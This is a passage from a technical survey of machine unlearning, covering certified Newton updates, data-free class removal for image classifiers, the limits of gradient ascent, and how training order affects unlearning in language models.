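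In these tests, the surrogate images came from the same collection as the training images. Basaran and colleagues also tried two separate collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, each as the surrogate for the other. Test accuracy was at most 0.9 points below that of the true-Hessian update. They also deleted an entire class of CIFAR-10 from a network with a linear approximation. Accuracy on that class was 5.1% with the surrogate and 4.2% with the true Hessian, so the surrogate method can work on a deletion that is far from random.

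However, the experiments use ε = 5,000 and δ = 1. Any two models satisfy the definition of certified unlearning when δ = 1, so the experiments don't test the certificate. A meaningful certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would require about 36,000 times as much noise for the same Δ. The reported accuracies therefore show how well the update works with almost no noise.

Basaran and colleagues also treat the constants in the bound as tuning parameters, which they acknowledge may make the certificates approximate. They set α, the smallest curvature, to 1.01 and β, the largest, to 1, but the smallest can't be larger than the largest. The penalty on large parameters guarantees a curvature of only 0.01. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, the bound applies only to requests to delete less than 1% of the data, and they deleted 10% in their experiments. The retained data may well add curvature, but someone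 who can't see them can't confirm how much.

### Is noise fitted to the request valid?

The bound includes the length of the forget gradient, so the noise depends on the forget data. The proof by Basaran and colleagues adds the same noise to the updated model and to the retrained one. But in the standard definition, the retrained model comes with an empty request, which supplies no forget gradient. Setting m to 0 in the formula gives no noise, so anyone could tell the two models apart.

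Heinzler and colleagues raise this objection to noise fitted to the forget set. It also applies to the estimated TV distance, since the unlearner computes that distance from a model trained on the forget data.

One repair is to set the noise in advance for the worst allowed request, by replacing the forget gradient's length with its maximum, L, and using fixed limits for m and TV. In the worked example, this raises the maximum Δ from 0.45 to 2.67. Moving to the centre of the ball instead would give an error of at most 0.045 for any request of up to 100 examples.

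Benarroch and colleagues instead change the definition. Their per-instance unlearning applies to one dataset and one deletion request, and both sides of the comparison use the unlearner calibrated for that request. This definition allows noise that depends on the forget gradient, so the surrogate method could satisfy it if its constants and estimated distance were true upper bounds.

The per-instance guarantee is weaker in several ways. The noise level may reveal something about the deleted data, and the guarantee doesn't cover this, although Benarroch and colleagues calculate the privacy loss separately. The guarantee also doesn't directly cover comparisons between forget sets or a series of requests. In return, easy deletions need less noise. In Benarroch and colleagues' experiments on image features, the noise required for the same certificate varied about tenfold between examples. Their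 method isn't forget-only, because it records one number per example during training and takes further gradient steps on the retained data after a request.

### Requests that change the distribution

The data people ask to have deleted is rarely a random sample of the training data. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of users in one jurisdiction exercising a new privacy right. Such requests leave the retained data with a different distribution from the original training data. A single Newton update may then approximate retraining poorly, and certifying it requires more noise.

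Guo and Cao replace the single update with a series of shorter ones. Each step follows the Newton direction but stays within a trust region, where they expect the quadratic approximation to hold. After each step, the algorithm compares the actual fall in the retained loss with the predicted fall. If the actual fall is too far below the prediction, it rejects the step and tries a shorter one.

Guo and Cao tested this on biased deletions from small neural networks. On CIFAR-10, an earlier single-step method scored 9.28 points below retraining on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, and the trust-region method scored 3.15 points below. On MNIST, the differences were 4.18 and 1.37 points. They note that the retrained models used for comparison also differed between methods, which may explain part of the improvement.

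This remedy needs the retained data at every step. The gradient identity gives the retained gradient only at the trained model, so someone with only the forget data can't compute it after the first step. Surrogate data could supply an estimate, but the algorithm would then check its predictions against the surrogate loss. Further steps would be most useful when requests are biased, but forget data are then the worst substitute for retained data, which makes the Hessian estimate of Ahmed and colleagues least reliable.

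For neural networks that learn their own features, even the true Hessian on the retained data may not be enough to estimate the retrained model. In the shortcut example of Dolgova and colleagues, the retrained model relies on a signal that the original model never learned. A Newton update uses only the gradient and curvature at the trained model, which may give little indication of what retraining from scratch would produce.

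## How well do image classifiers forget without retained images?

Most unlearning methods for neural networks train the network further until it makes mistakes on the forget data, rather than trying to calculate the weights that retraining would produce. They use generated or unrelated images in place of the retained ones to preserve the rest of what the network learned. None of the methods below is certified as equivalent to retraining, so the evidence for them is experimental.

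### Noise, and distillation through a filter

In *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) gave their unlearner only the trained model and the names of the classes to forget. It had no images, not even the ones to be forgotten, which the forget-only setting allows.

Their first method starts from random pixels and adjusts them to minimize the model's loss for each retained class and maximize it for the forgotten class. The network then trains on both kinds of noise. When they used this method to remove one class of CIFAR-10 from AllCNN, a small convolutional network, accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 84.05% to 20.48%.

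Their second method, gated knowledge transfer, uses distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher):

1. The trained model is the teacher. The student has the same architecture and random starting parameters.
2. A generator learns to produce images on which teacher and student disagree as much as possible.
3. A filter discards every image to which the teacher gives the forgotten class a probability of 1% or more.
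4. The student trains to match the teacher on the remaining images.

On the same task, the student's accuracy was 81.97% on the nine other classes and 0% on the removed one. Retraining gave 85.72% and 0%. The method was much less reliable with other networks. With ResNet9, accuracy on the other CIFAR-10 classes was 56.83%, compared with 85.61% for retraining.

Even these figures are optimistic, because Chundawat and colleagues used real data to choose which version of the model to report from each training run. Among the versions with 0% accuracy on the forgotten class, they picked the one with the best accuracy on the retained data. Someone without the retained data can't make that choice, and the stopping point affects the results. On MNIST, accuracy on the forgotten digit rose sharply after about 250 of the 4,000 rounds of training.

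The generator causes this problem. Once the student matches the teacher on the retained classes, the two differ mainly on the forgotten class, so the generator produces more and more images of it. *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning* (2024) found that this also slows learning, because the filter discards so many images. Its remedy includes a new generator objective that makes such images rarer.

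The filter works for whole classes but not for chosen examples. If a request names 50 of 5,000 dog photographs, the teacher's class probabilities don't separate those 50 from the others. A filter on dogs would remove all 5,000, and without a filter the student would copy whatever the teacher had learned from the 50.

### Zero is the wrong target for random images

A model retrained without any dog images never outputs the label "dog", so it scores 0% on them. But if the forget set is a random sample of all the classes, the retrained model should do as well on the forgotten images as on any other images it never trained on. In *Is Retain Set All You Need in Machine Unlearning?* (Bonato, Cotogni and Sabetta, 2024), a ResNet-18 retrained without a random 10% of CIFAR-10 correctly classified 84.56% of the removed images and 84.13% of the test images. Test accuracy is therefore a good estimate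 of the score an unlearned model should get on a random forget set, and measuring it doesn't require retraining.

After class removal, a model should score 0% on the removed class, but this is easy to achieve by deleting the class's output from the network's last layer. The deletion requires no data and never turns a correct answer on another class into a wrong one, so accuracy on the other classes stays the same or rises. However, it only suppresses the class, because all the internal features remain. High accuracy on the retained classes and 0% on the removed one therefore don't show that a method has done more than suppress the class. Suppression is the goal in some papers. *A Universal Source-Free Class Unlearning Framework via Synthetic Embeddings*, for example, defines class unlearning as removing a model's ability to recognize the class by reshaping its decision boundaries.

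### Attempts to forget chosen images

Cha and colleagues tried to extend zero-shot unlearning to individual images by using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them. Ahmed and colleagues report that this works for only a few images, and that forgetting more significantly reduces accuracy on both the test data and the retained data.

*An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Fogarty and colleagues, 2024) presents Just in Time (JiT), a method that relates an example's influence to the information the model gained from it. JiT creates slightly perturbed copies of each forget image and trains the model so that its output changes little between them. The idea is that a model's output changes sharply around an example it has memorized, so the training smooths the output there.

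Boundary Unlearning, a 2023 method by Min Chen and colleagues, gives each forget image the label of the nearest wrong class and trains the model on the new labels. This moves the decision boundary across the forget images. The method suits forgetting whole classes, because a model retrained without a random image would usually not assign that image to the nearest wrong class.

SCAR, a method by Bonato and colleagues, changes the network's internal features for an image instead of the image's label. During the original training, the developer stores the mean and covariance of each class's features. The unlearner later pushes each forget image's features towards the nearest other class, measuring distance relative to that class's spread in each direction. The unlearner also trains the network to keep its original outputs on 10,000 unrelated photographs from ImageNet. SCAR needs no retained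 images, but it falls outside the forget-only setting because it needs stored statistics and surrogate data.

The unrelated images were essential for random forget sets. Removing a random 10% of CIFAR-100 reduced test accuracy from about 77% to 18.83% without them, but only to 73.23% with them. The difference was much smaller when a single class was removed, with accuracy of 66.90% without them and 72.93% with them. Random forget images come from the same classes as the retained ones, so pushing them into other classes damages every class.

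The choice of unrelated images made little difference as long as they were real pictures. After one CIFAR-100 class was removed, accuracy on the other classes was 72.93% with ImageNet pictures, 71.61% with COCO pictures, and 16.62% with random noise.

### Proxies made from the forget images

In *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) create substitutes for the retained images by altering each forget image just enough for the model to assign it to its second most likely class. They use the altered image as a proxy for that class.

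The proxies show which directions in each layer the other classes depend on. Suppose a layer has one output, w·r, where r is its input and w its weights. A training step on the forget input (0.6, 0.8) changes w along that direction. If a retained input is (1, 0), a step of length 1 changes its output by 0.6. If the proxies show that retained inputs lie along (1, 0), the method removes this part of the step and leaves (0, 0.8). The output for (1, 0) then stays fixed, while the output for the forget input changes by 0.64 instead of 1. But the method protects only directions that appear among the proxies, so the output for another retained input at (0.8, 0.6) would still change by 0.48.

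In a deep network, Chen and colleagues find these directions for every layer from about 100 proxies per class. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, training on random labels for one forgotten digit reduced accuracy on the other digits from 95.52% to 80.41%. Projecting each step with the directions found from the proxies kept it at 95.01%. Projecting with random directions lowered it to 59.08%, so the information in the proxies matters.

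The method also chooses new labels for the forget images. It estimates how training on each possible label would change the loss on the proxies, and picks labels that lower it without being close to the true label. On CIFAR-10 this added 1.77 to 3.27 percentage points. Accuracy on the retained classes rose from 83.80% in the original model to 85.47%. Chen and colleagues attribute this increase to the new labels, but they don't compare the result with deleting the forgotten class's output, which can also raise accuracy on the other classes.

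The experiments tested only the removal of whole classes, where thousands of forget images can supply proxies. A request to delete one photograph would supply only one proxy, covering one class.

### Sampling from the classifier

*Efficient Source-free Unlearning via Energy-Guided Data Synthesis and Discrimination-Aware Multitask Optimization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates images for both the retained and the forgotten classes using only the classifier. Like the distance estimate of Basaran and colleagues, it treats the classifier as a model of its own training images. Each possible image has an energy, which is low if the classifier confidently assigns the image to the desired class. The sampler starts from noise and repeatedly moves the image towards lower energy, adding a little randomness each time. To save time, it uses momentum and recomputes the gradient at the end of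 each step, which allows longer steps.

The network then trains on the generated images with three objectives: a high loss on the forgotten class, a low loss on the others, and features that are close together within each retained class and far apart between classes. These objectives often conflict, so each update favours the one that is improving least while staying near the average of the three. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three datasets. According to Deep Paper, a website that summarizes research, accuracy on the forgotten class was 0%, and the generated images look like noise to people.

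*RUAGO* (Lee et al., 2025) instead uses a generator already trained on other images. The samples progress from simple to more complex, and a further step aligns them with the original training distribution. The network learns to keep its old outputs on these samples and to match soft labels on the forget images. These labels spread the probability over several classes, and an adversarial attack sets their values. Lee and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of methods that use retained data.

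*DISCERN* (2026) replays internal features instead of images. It fits a distribution to each class's features once, and later feeds samples from these distributions into the last part of the network, bypassing the earlier layers. If forgetting changes those earlier layers, real retained images will produce different features from the ones the method replays.

### Redistributing the probability

Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026), in *RKLU*, use only the forget images and generate no others. For each image, they take the original model's probabilities, set the labelled class to zero and divide its probability equally among the other classes. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is the one to forget, each of the other two gains 0.35, so the target is 0, 0.55 and 0.45. They then train the network to minimize the KL divergence of its output from this target.

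The divergence here starts at 1.23 and reaches zero when the output matches the target, which gives training a clear stopping point. The target keeps the other classes in the same order but reduces their ratio from 2 to about 1.2. The method does not measure how the updates affect other images.

### Results for whole classes

The table shows accuracy after class removal. Retraining gives 0% on the removed classes in every case.

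| Method | Dataset and network | Training images removed | Other classes, unlearned | Other classes, retrained | Gap in points | Removed classes, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated transfer | CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 5,000 (1 class) | 81.97% | 85.72% | −3.75 | 0% |
| SCAR | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5,000 (1 class) | 87.71% | 88.05% | −0.34 | 0.97% |
| SCAR | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 500 (1 class) | 72.93% | 77.97% | −5.04 | 2.00% |
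| Adversarial proxies | CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 5,000 (1 class) | 85.47% | 86.57% | −1.10 | 1.40% |
| Adversarial proxies | CIFAR-100, ResNet | 5,000 (10 classes) | 75.54% | 75.36% | +0.18 | 2.00% |
| Boundary Unlearning | TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 500 (1 class) | 57.21% | 66.34% | −9.13 | 4% |
| JiT | TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 500 (1 class) | 52% | 66.34% | −14.34 | 0% |
| RKLU | TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 500 (1 class) | 66.47% | 66.34% | +0.13 | 0% |

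The newer methods come close to retraining, but a small gap can be partly accidental. In Kumar and colleagues' TinyImageNet experiment, the original ResNet-18 scored 70.21% on the 199 retained classes, almost four points more than the retrained one. Removing one class shouldn't make the others harder to classify, so differences in training probably explain the retrained model's lower score. With a vision transformer, RKLU scored 84.07%, closer to the original model's 85.28% than to the retrained model's 80.20%.

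Removing a class is harder when it resembles others. Kumar and colleagues also removed single classes from groups of similar ones, such as babies from a group that includes boys, girls, men and women. With ResNet-18, accuracy on the retained data was 72.98% after unlearning, compared with 82.91% after retraining.

Membership inference can also reveal differences that accuracy does not. Chen and colleagues removed three digits from SVHN and ran a membership inference attack on the forgotten images. The attack was right 67.57% of the time on the original model, 39.38% on the retrained one and 47.81% after their method. Accuracy on the other digits was slightly higher than after retraining, but the model's behaviour on the forgotten images still differed from the retrained model's.

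### Results for random images

Far fewer experiments cover random forget sets. All those in the table use ResNet-18, and Kumar and colleagues give no retrained model for theirs.

| Method | Dataset | Images removed | Test, original | Test, unlearned | Test, retrained | Forgotten, unlearned | Forgotten, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 88.54% | 86.14% | 84.13% | 88.40% | 84.56% |
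| SCAR | CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 77.23% | 73.23% | 77.27% | 75.63% | 76.87% |
| SCAR | TinyImageNet | 10,000 | 68.08% | 61.35% | 63.45% | 66.51% | 63.24% |
| RKLU | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 95.32% | 93.60% | – | 95% | – |
| RKLU | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 95.32% | 82.49% | – | 80.42% | – |
| JiT | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 95.32% | 80.82% | – | 78.73% | – |

SCAR's scores on the forgotten images look close to those of retraining largely because the method stops as soon as accuracy on the forget set falls to the original model's test accuracy. The average scores can match even if SCAR's model and a retrained model misclassify different images. Membership inference adds little evidence here, since on CIFAR-10 the attack scored only 54.62 on the original model, compared with 50 for chance.

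RKLU handled forgetting 100 images fairly well. Its accuracy on them was 95%, about what a retrained model would probably have scored, and its test accuracy fell by 1.7 points. However, that 95% differs from the original model's 100% by just five images. When RKLU forgot 500 images, only 1% of the training data, test accuracy fell by about 13 points, and accuracy on the forgotten images was about 15 points below what retraining would be expected to give.

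The RKLU target is wrong when the forgotten images are chosen at random. It gives the correct class zero probability on every forgotten image, whereas a retrained model would classify most of them correctly. If training reached the target, the model's errors would reveal which images someone had asked to delete.

### What generated images can recover

A generator that uses only the model and the forget data can't add information about the retained data, so the impossibility result of Radić and colleagues still applies.

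Generated images can still help keep the model's behavior on retained images from drifting. The unlearner can compute the original model's output for any input but doesn't know which inputs matter. Generated proxies that produce internal features similar to those of the retained images partly fill this gap. In Chen and colleagues' plots, the proxies overlap best with real images from classes next to the forgotten one, while more distant classes require larger alterations. Retained images unlike any proxy lack this protection, and if there are few of them, average accuracy may not show the damage.

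The labels on generated images are a separate problem, because they come from a model that was trained on the forget data. Suppose 50 wolf photographs were labeled "dog" and shifted the model's boundary between the two classes. The model uses the shifted boundary to label generated images near it, so training on those images preserves the mistake that the deletion should undo. Retraining without the 50 photographs would move the boundary back. The unrelated photographs in SCAR have the same weakness, since the original model supplies their outputs too. Correcting the boundary would take wolf and dog pictures with labels from another source, and a generator can't get those from the model.

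## Why does gradient ascent on the forget data miss the retrained model?

Gradient ascent is the simplest forget-only method for neural networks. The unlearner computes the gradient of the loss on the forget data and changes the parameters to increase that loss. This method needs no generated images or new labels.

The forget and retained gradients cancel at an optimum, so the first step of ascent on the forget loss of a fully trained model is also a step of descent on the retained loss. The difficulty is knowing when to stop the ascent.

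### An unknown stopping point

In the one-number model, the forget example (1, 3) has the loss (w − 3)²/2. With a step size of 0.1, each step of ascent multiplies the distance between w and 3 by 1.1. Starting from w = 1, the model after t steps is

w = 3 − 2 × 1.1^t

| Steps | w | Forget loss | Retained loss, set A | Retained loss, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
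| 4 | 0.07 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 7 | −0.90 | 7.6 | 0.01 | 3.9 |
| 10 | −2.19 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 14.4 |

Gradient ascent comes closest to the retraining target after two steps if the retained data are set B (target 0.5) and after seven if they are set A (target −1). Taking seven steps when the retained data are B raises the retained loss from 0.5 to about 3.9. The forget loss rises identically in both cases, so it can't show when to stop. Knowing the retrained model's loss on the forget example, which is 8 for A and 3.1 for B, would help, but computing it requires the retrained model.

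Gradient ascent on the forget data speeds up as it runs, because the forget gradient grows from size 2 at the start to 3.9 after seven steps. Descent on the retained data would instead slow down near the retrained model, where the retained gradient shrinks to zero.

Language models have a similar problem. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of one). *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) points out that ascent lowers that token's score at a rate proportional to 1 − p, which approaches its maximum as p approaches zero. The loss has no upper limit, so ascent has no maximum to converge to. In the paper's experiments, the loss on retained text exploded within tens of steps, and the model eventually produced noise.

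With more than one parameter, gradient ascent may miss the retrained model even if it stops at the best possible moment. Suppose the retained loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 4 in another, and the forget gradient is equally large in both. Retraining then moves the model four times as far in the first direction as in the second. Ascent on a single example with squared loss moves it equally far in both, so even at its closest point, the model is still about half the original distance from the retrained model.

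Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, tries to estimate the stopping point from similar texts that the model never trained on. The model's losses on those texts give a target range for each forget example. Below the range, the method pushes the loss up, as ascent does. Within the range the push fades, and above the range the method can push the loss back down. On MUSE-News, a collection of news articles for testing unlearning, plain ascent raised the average forget loss from 0.58 to 1.87 and the retained loss almost as much, from 0.76 to 2.02. With the target range, the forget loss ended at 1.56 and the retained loss at 1.67.

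But few examples landed inside the range. After 40 steps, 57.5% of the forget examples that Yao checked were still below it and 30% were above. After 50 steps, 56% were above. With another random seed, 93% were still below after 50 steps. The method also needs suitable unseen text, so it falls outside the forget-only setting. If the request is unusual, similar text may be hard to find, and its losses may be a poor guide to those of a retrained model.

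### When one step is enough

Ascent can work if the training examples barely interact. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study inputs that are nearly orthogonal, which means that moving the parameters along one input hardly changes the output on any other. A linear classifier trained for long enough on separable data approaches the direction of the hard-margin support vector machine, which is a weighted sum of the training inputs:

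w = Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ

The gradient for a forget example points along that example's input, so a single ascent step of the right size subtracts the example's term from the sum. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the other terms are already close to their values in the retrained model.

The right size depends on the example's weight λ. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal, the unlearner can calculate λ, because the other examples contribute nothing to the model's output on the forget input. The model and the forget data then determine the retraining target. By contrast, Radić and colleagues constructed a support vector machine collision in which the retained inputs lie at 45 and 135 degrees to the forget input.

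The theorem requires the inner product of any two inputs, each of length about 1, to be at most 0.1/(4m) for m training examples. For 10,000 examples, the limit is 0.0000025. Random inputs in d dimensions typically have inner products of about 1/√d, so meeting this limit would require more than 100 billion dimensions. Melamed and colleagues extend the result to two-layer networks, but guarantee only that the unlearned network is close to some solution that meets the optimality conditions for the retained data. Retraining may reach a different solution.

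Dolgova and colleagues prove that, on their shortcut dataset, gradient ascent eventually reaches the retrained model's balance between the shortcut and the second signal, but can take nearly as long as retraining from scratch. Training on random labels for the forget examples never reaches that balance. With a forget set of 1% of the data, the shortcut remains about 50 times as strong as the second signal.

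### Forget data that resemble the retained data

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, attribute the failures of ascent to statistical dependence between the forget and retained data. The clearest case is a random forget set, on which a retrained model should be about as accurate as on test data. With n forget examples, the two accuracies differ by ε or more with a probability of at most

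2 exp(−2nε²)

For 500 images and a difference of ten percentage points, that probability is less than one in 10,000. If gradient ascent pushes accuracy on the forget images far below test accuracy, the model does worse on those images than the retrained model would.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues conclude that ascent can't unlearn random sets without degrading the model. The bound doesn't prove this, because a model that has memorized its training images can lose some accuracy on them before that accuracy falls to the level it gets on test images. The bound is also very uninformative for a set of only ten images.

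The main theory concerns descent-ascent, which lowers the average retained loss while raising the average forget loss. This method needs the retained data, so its failures can't be due to missing information. The analysis uses a form of logistic regression with an exponential loss and a penalty λw²/2. In the simplest version, each group of data has its own parameter, and all examples in the group push it in the same direction.

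Suppose there are 900 retained and 100 forget examples, and λ is 0.01. One group has 400 of the retained examples and 20 of the forget examples. Their formulas give these values for the group's parameter:

- 2.73 in the original model
- 2.77 after retraining, because the group makes up 44% of the retained data and only 42% of the full data
- 2.34 after descent-ascent

Descent-ascent moves this parameter in the wrong direction from the start, so stopping early can't help, and leaving the parameter unchanged would be better. This happens partly because the method averages each set separately, which gives a forget example nine times the weight of a retained one.

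Plain ascent on the forget loss would also lower this parameter, even though the original model is at an optimum, because it leaves out the penalty. The forget and retained gradients cancel at that optimum only if the forget loss includes the forget examples' share of the penalty, which here is a tenth. If the unlearner includes that share, the first step raises the parameter, as retraining does.

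Further training on the retained data may not repair the damage. In another example, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues place five negatives at −1, four positives at 1, one negative at 3 and four positives at 4 on a line. A request deletes two of the positives at 4. The retrained classifier misclassifies only the point at 3. In descent-ascent, the two deleted points cancel the two that remain at 4, so the method settles on a boundary that misclassifies the remaining two. This boundary is a local minimum of the retained loss, so ordinary gradient descent doesn't leave it.

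### Most runs do nothing or break the model

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also tested ascent on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, with nine forget sets of 10 to 500 CIFAR-10 images. Three sets were random, and the other six contained images that strongly influence the model's predictions. For each setting, they compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones on how strongly the models favoured the correct class for each image.

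The experiments covered 35 combinations of step size and duration for plain ascent, and 48 settings for descent-ascent. Most runs either left the model almost unchanged or badly damaged it. For one set of highly influential images, no run showed signs of unlearning. For random images, some ascent runs came closer to the retrained model on the forget set but considerably degraded performance elsewhere. The best results came from descent-ascent on another influential set, where some runs moved closer to the retrained model without badly damaging performance. Those runs used about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

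When the forget set had only ten random images, some plain ascent runs appeared to succeed. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this success an illusion, because identifying those runs required the retrained models. Models also seem to unlearn different images at different rates, so a single stopping point may not suit the whole forget set.

These experiments fit the dependence explanation but don't isolate it, because the influential images differ from random ones both in how much they affect the model and in how they relate to the retained data. It is also still unknown which correlations do the most harm. Research on language models gives the explanation some support. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Baluta and colleagues in which forget data unlike the rest of the training data needed more ascent but gave better unlearning. Forget data similar to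 the rest was unlearned faster, but unlearning it severely reduced the model's usefulness.

A method that does almost nothing looks successful in such tests on MNIST. The dataset contains many near-duplicate digits, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that the original and retrained models hardly differed on the forget images, even after a 10% deletion. For the same reason, the high accuracy that Qiao and colleagues reported on MNIST after deleting 20% of the images is probably weak evidence of forgetting.

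### The same data in a different order

Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on examples of safe behaviour. The final model depends on the order of the stages. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, by Yu, He and colleagues, studies how this order affects gradient ascent.

We can show the effect with the one-number model. Suppose training starts at w = 0 and uses one example per stage. Each stage penalizes moving away from the previous stage's result, so w moves only halfway to that stage's example's anchor. The retained example is (1, −1) and the forget example is (1, 3).

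| Order | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Retraining target | Ascent steps to closest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget example first | 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Forget example last | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.5 | 7 |

The two models were trained on the same data and have the same retraining target, but reaching it takes a different amount of ascent for each. If both take seven ascent steps, the gap between them grows from 1 to 1.95.

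Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, with a similar penalty at each stage, and then undergo the same ascent on k forget examples. Let X be the matrix of forget inputs, η the step size and Δ₀ the initial difference between the models' parameters. When we subtract one model's update from the other's, the forget labels cancel, and the difference after t steps is

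Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

Any part of Δ₀ in the directions of the forget inputs grows exponentially, and the rest stays fixed. The paper shows that the growing part is non-zero with probability 1 for data from continuous distributions. After t steps, for large enough t, the average squared difference between the two models' test predictions is at least C(1 + ρ)^(2t), where C and ρ are positive constants that depend on the inputs, the step size and Δ₀. Once this difference exceeds 4ε, the two models can't both be within ε of the same retrained model by this measure.

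If every input in one stage is orthogonal to every input in the other, Δ₀ is zero and the order makes no difference. Dependence between examples therefore causes this problem too.

### Four training orders for language models

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematical reasoning, and refusing unsafe requests. They kept the first three stages in that order and varied whether the refusal stage came first, second, third or last. They then used the refusal data as the forget set for one pass of gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO.

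The table gives the results for ascent. The middle columns show how much the average log probability of a standard refusal and 20 paraphrases fell, so higher numbers mean more forgetting. The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest change in accuracy across the four orders on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last | Spread in GSM8K change (points) |
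|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 | 28.4 |

The spread exceeds 20 points in four of the five models. Yu and colleagues describe it as a difference in how much accuracy unlearning destroys, but by their scoring, Llama 13B's accuracy rose with every order, by 12 to 36 points. The order clearly affected the outcome, but not always by changing how much accuracy the model lost.

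Under gradient ascent, all five models forgot least when they had learned the refusals last. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. They report one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their results show two, both with SimNPO on Qwen models. In Qwen 14B, ascent made refusals slightly more likely on average.

The staged one-number model also shows a recency effect. The last stage leaves w close to the forget example's anchor, where the forget gradient is small, so ascent starts slowly. Yu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for language models, whose training usually ends with a falling step size that may fit the model especially well to its most recent data. But the starting loss can't be the whole explanation, because some Llama models with nearly identical initial predictions still diverged during unlearning. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning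 in LLMs* (2025) suggests that how the training data present a fact may also affect how hard it is to remove.

Models that forgot more slowly often had less damage to their other abilities. One exception was the Qwen 1.5B model that had learned the refusals last, which at a higher learning rate was both the slowest to forget and the most damaged.

The order also affected whether forgetting spread to other wordings. In a smaller experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, Yu and colleagues taught the model a refusal and two differently worded unsafe answers to each of 40 prompts, in six different orders. They then applied ascent to one of the unsafe wordings, the target. Both unsafe wordings became less likely in the two orders where the model had learned the target first. In the other four, only the target became less likely. For someone who wants suppression, those four runs would have failed even though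 the loss on the forget text rose as intended.

### What the impossibility result covers

From these results, Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearner for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties:

- path-independence, meaning that it doesn't need to know the training history
- locality, meaning that it uses only gradients on the forget data
- retrain equivalence

The theorem is narrower than this because it covers only gradient ascent on linear models, with the same number of steps for both orders, and its bound applies only after enough steps. The proof doesn't rule out a local method that sets the number of steps based on the model it receives. In the staged one-number model, for example, three steps from 0.25 and seven steps from 1.25 both end within 0.2 of the target.

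Radić and colleagues argue from a single trained model that has several possible retraining targets, whereas in the theorem about training order, two different models share one target. An unlearner can treat these two models differently because it can distinguish them.

Not knowing the training order can still cause a collision. The staged model ends at 0.25 whether it trains on the forget example and then a retained example at −1, or on a retained example at −5 and then the forget example. The retraining target is −0.5 in the first case and −2.5 in the second. Here, an unlearner that knows the training rule and the retained example's stiffness needs only one more bit of history, the order, to calculate the exact target from w and the forget example.

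There may also be more than one retraining target, because when the retained data span several training stages, retraining in a different order can give a different model. For example, with retained examples at −1 and 1, the staged model ends at 0.25 or −0.25, depending on which comes last. It seems fairest to compare each unlearned model with one retrained in its own order, and the formal definition used by Radić and colleagues allows this because it treats a dataset as an ordered list. Two unlearned models that move apart could then each be close to its own target for a while, although ascent would eventually move both away from their targets.

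The formula for Δ_t applies to any initial difference between two models, so it also covers differences caused by random seeds. When Yu and colleagues repeated the Qwen 1.5B experiment with four seeds, the results were close together at first and spread out as unlearning continued. Dolgova and colleagues compare sets of retrained models instead of single ones, because learned features can also differ between seeds.

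Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use retained data, change the original training to prepare for deletion, or rely on certified procedures that require stronger assumptions. For example, *Revisiting the Past* (2025) proposes unlearning with a stored history of model states.

The language model experiments do have a common retraining target, because removing the refusal stage from any of the four orders leaves the same three stages in the same order. Yu and colleagues didn't train a model on those three stages alone, so their results show that the unlearned models differ from one another, but not how far any of them is from the retrained model, or whether ascent comes close to it under one of the orders.

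## Can damage to retained behaviour be bounded without seeing the retained data?

A bound on damage to retained behaviour is useful only if the method also forgets something, since leaving the model unchanged does no damage. The forget loss doesn't measure how much an update damages retained behaviour, so a bound has to rest on assumptions about the retained loss or on other data that stand in for the retained examples.

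### The basic bound

Let g be the gradient of the retained loss at the trained model, and let δ be the update. Assume this gradient changes by at most β, called the smoothness constant, for each unit of distance the model moves. For a convex loss, β is the largest curvature in any direction.

After a fraction t of the update, the gradient differs from g by at most βt‖δ‖, so the retained loss is rising at a rate of at most g·δ + βt‖δ‖². Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives

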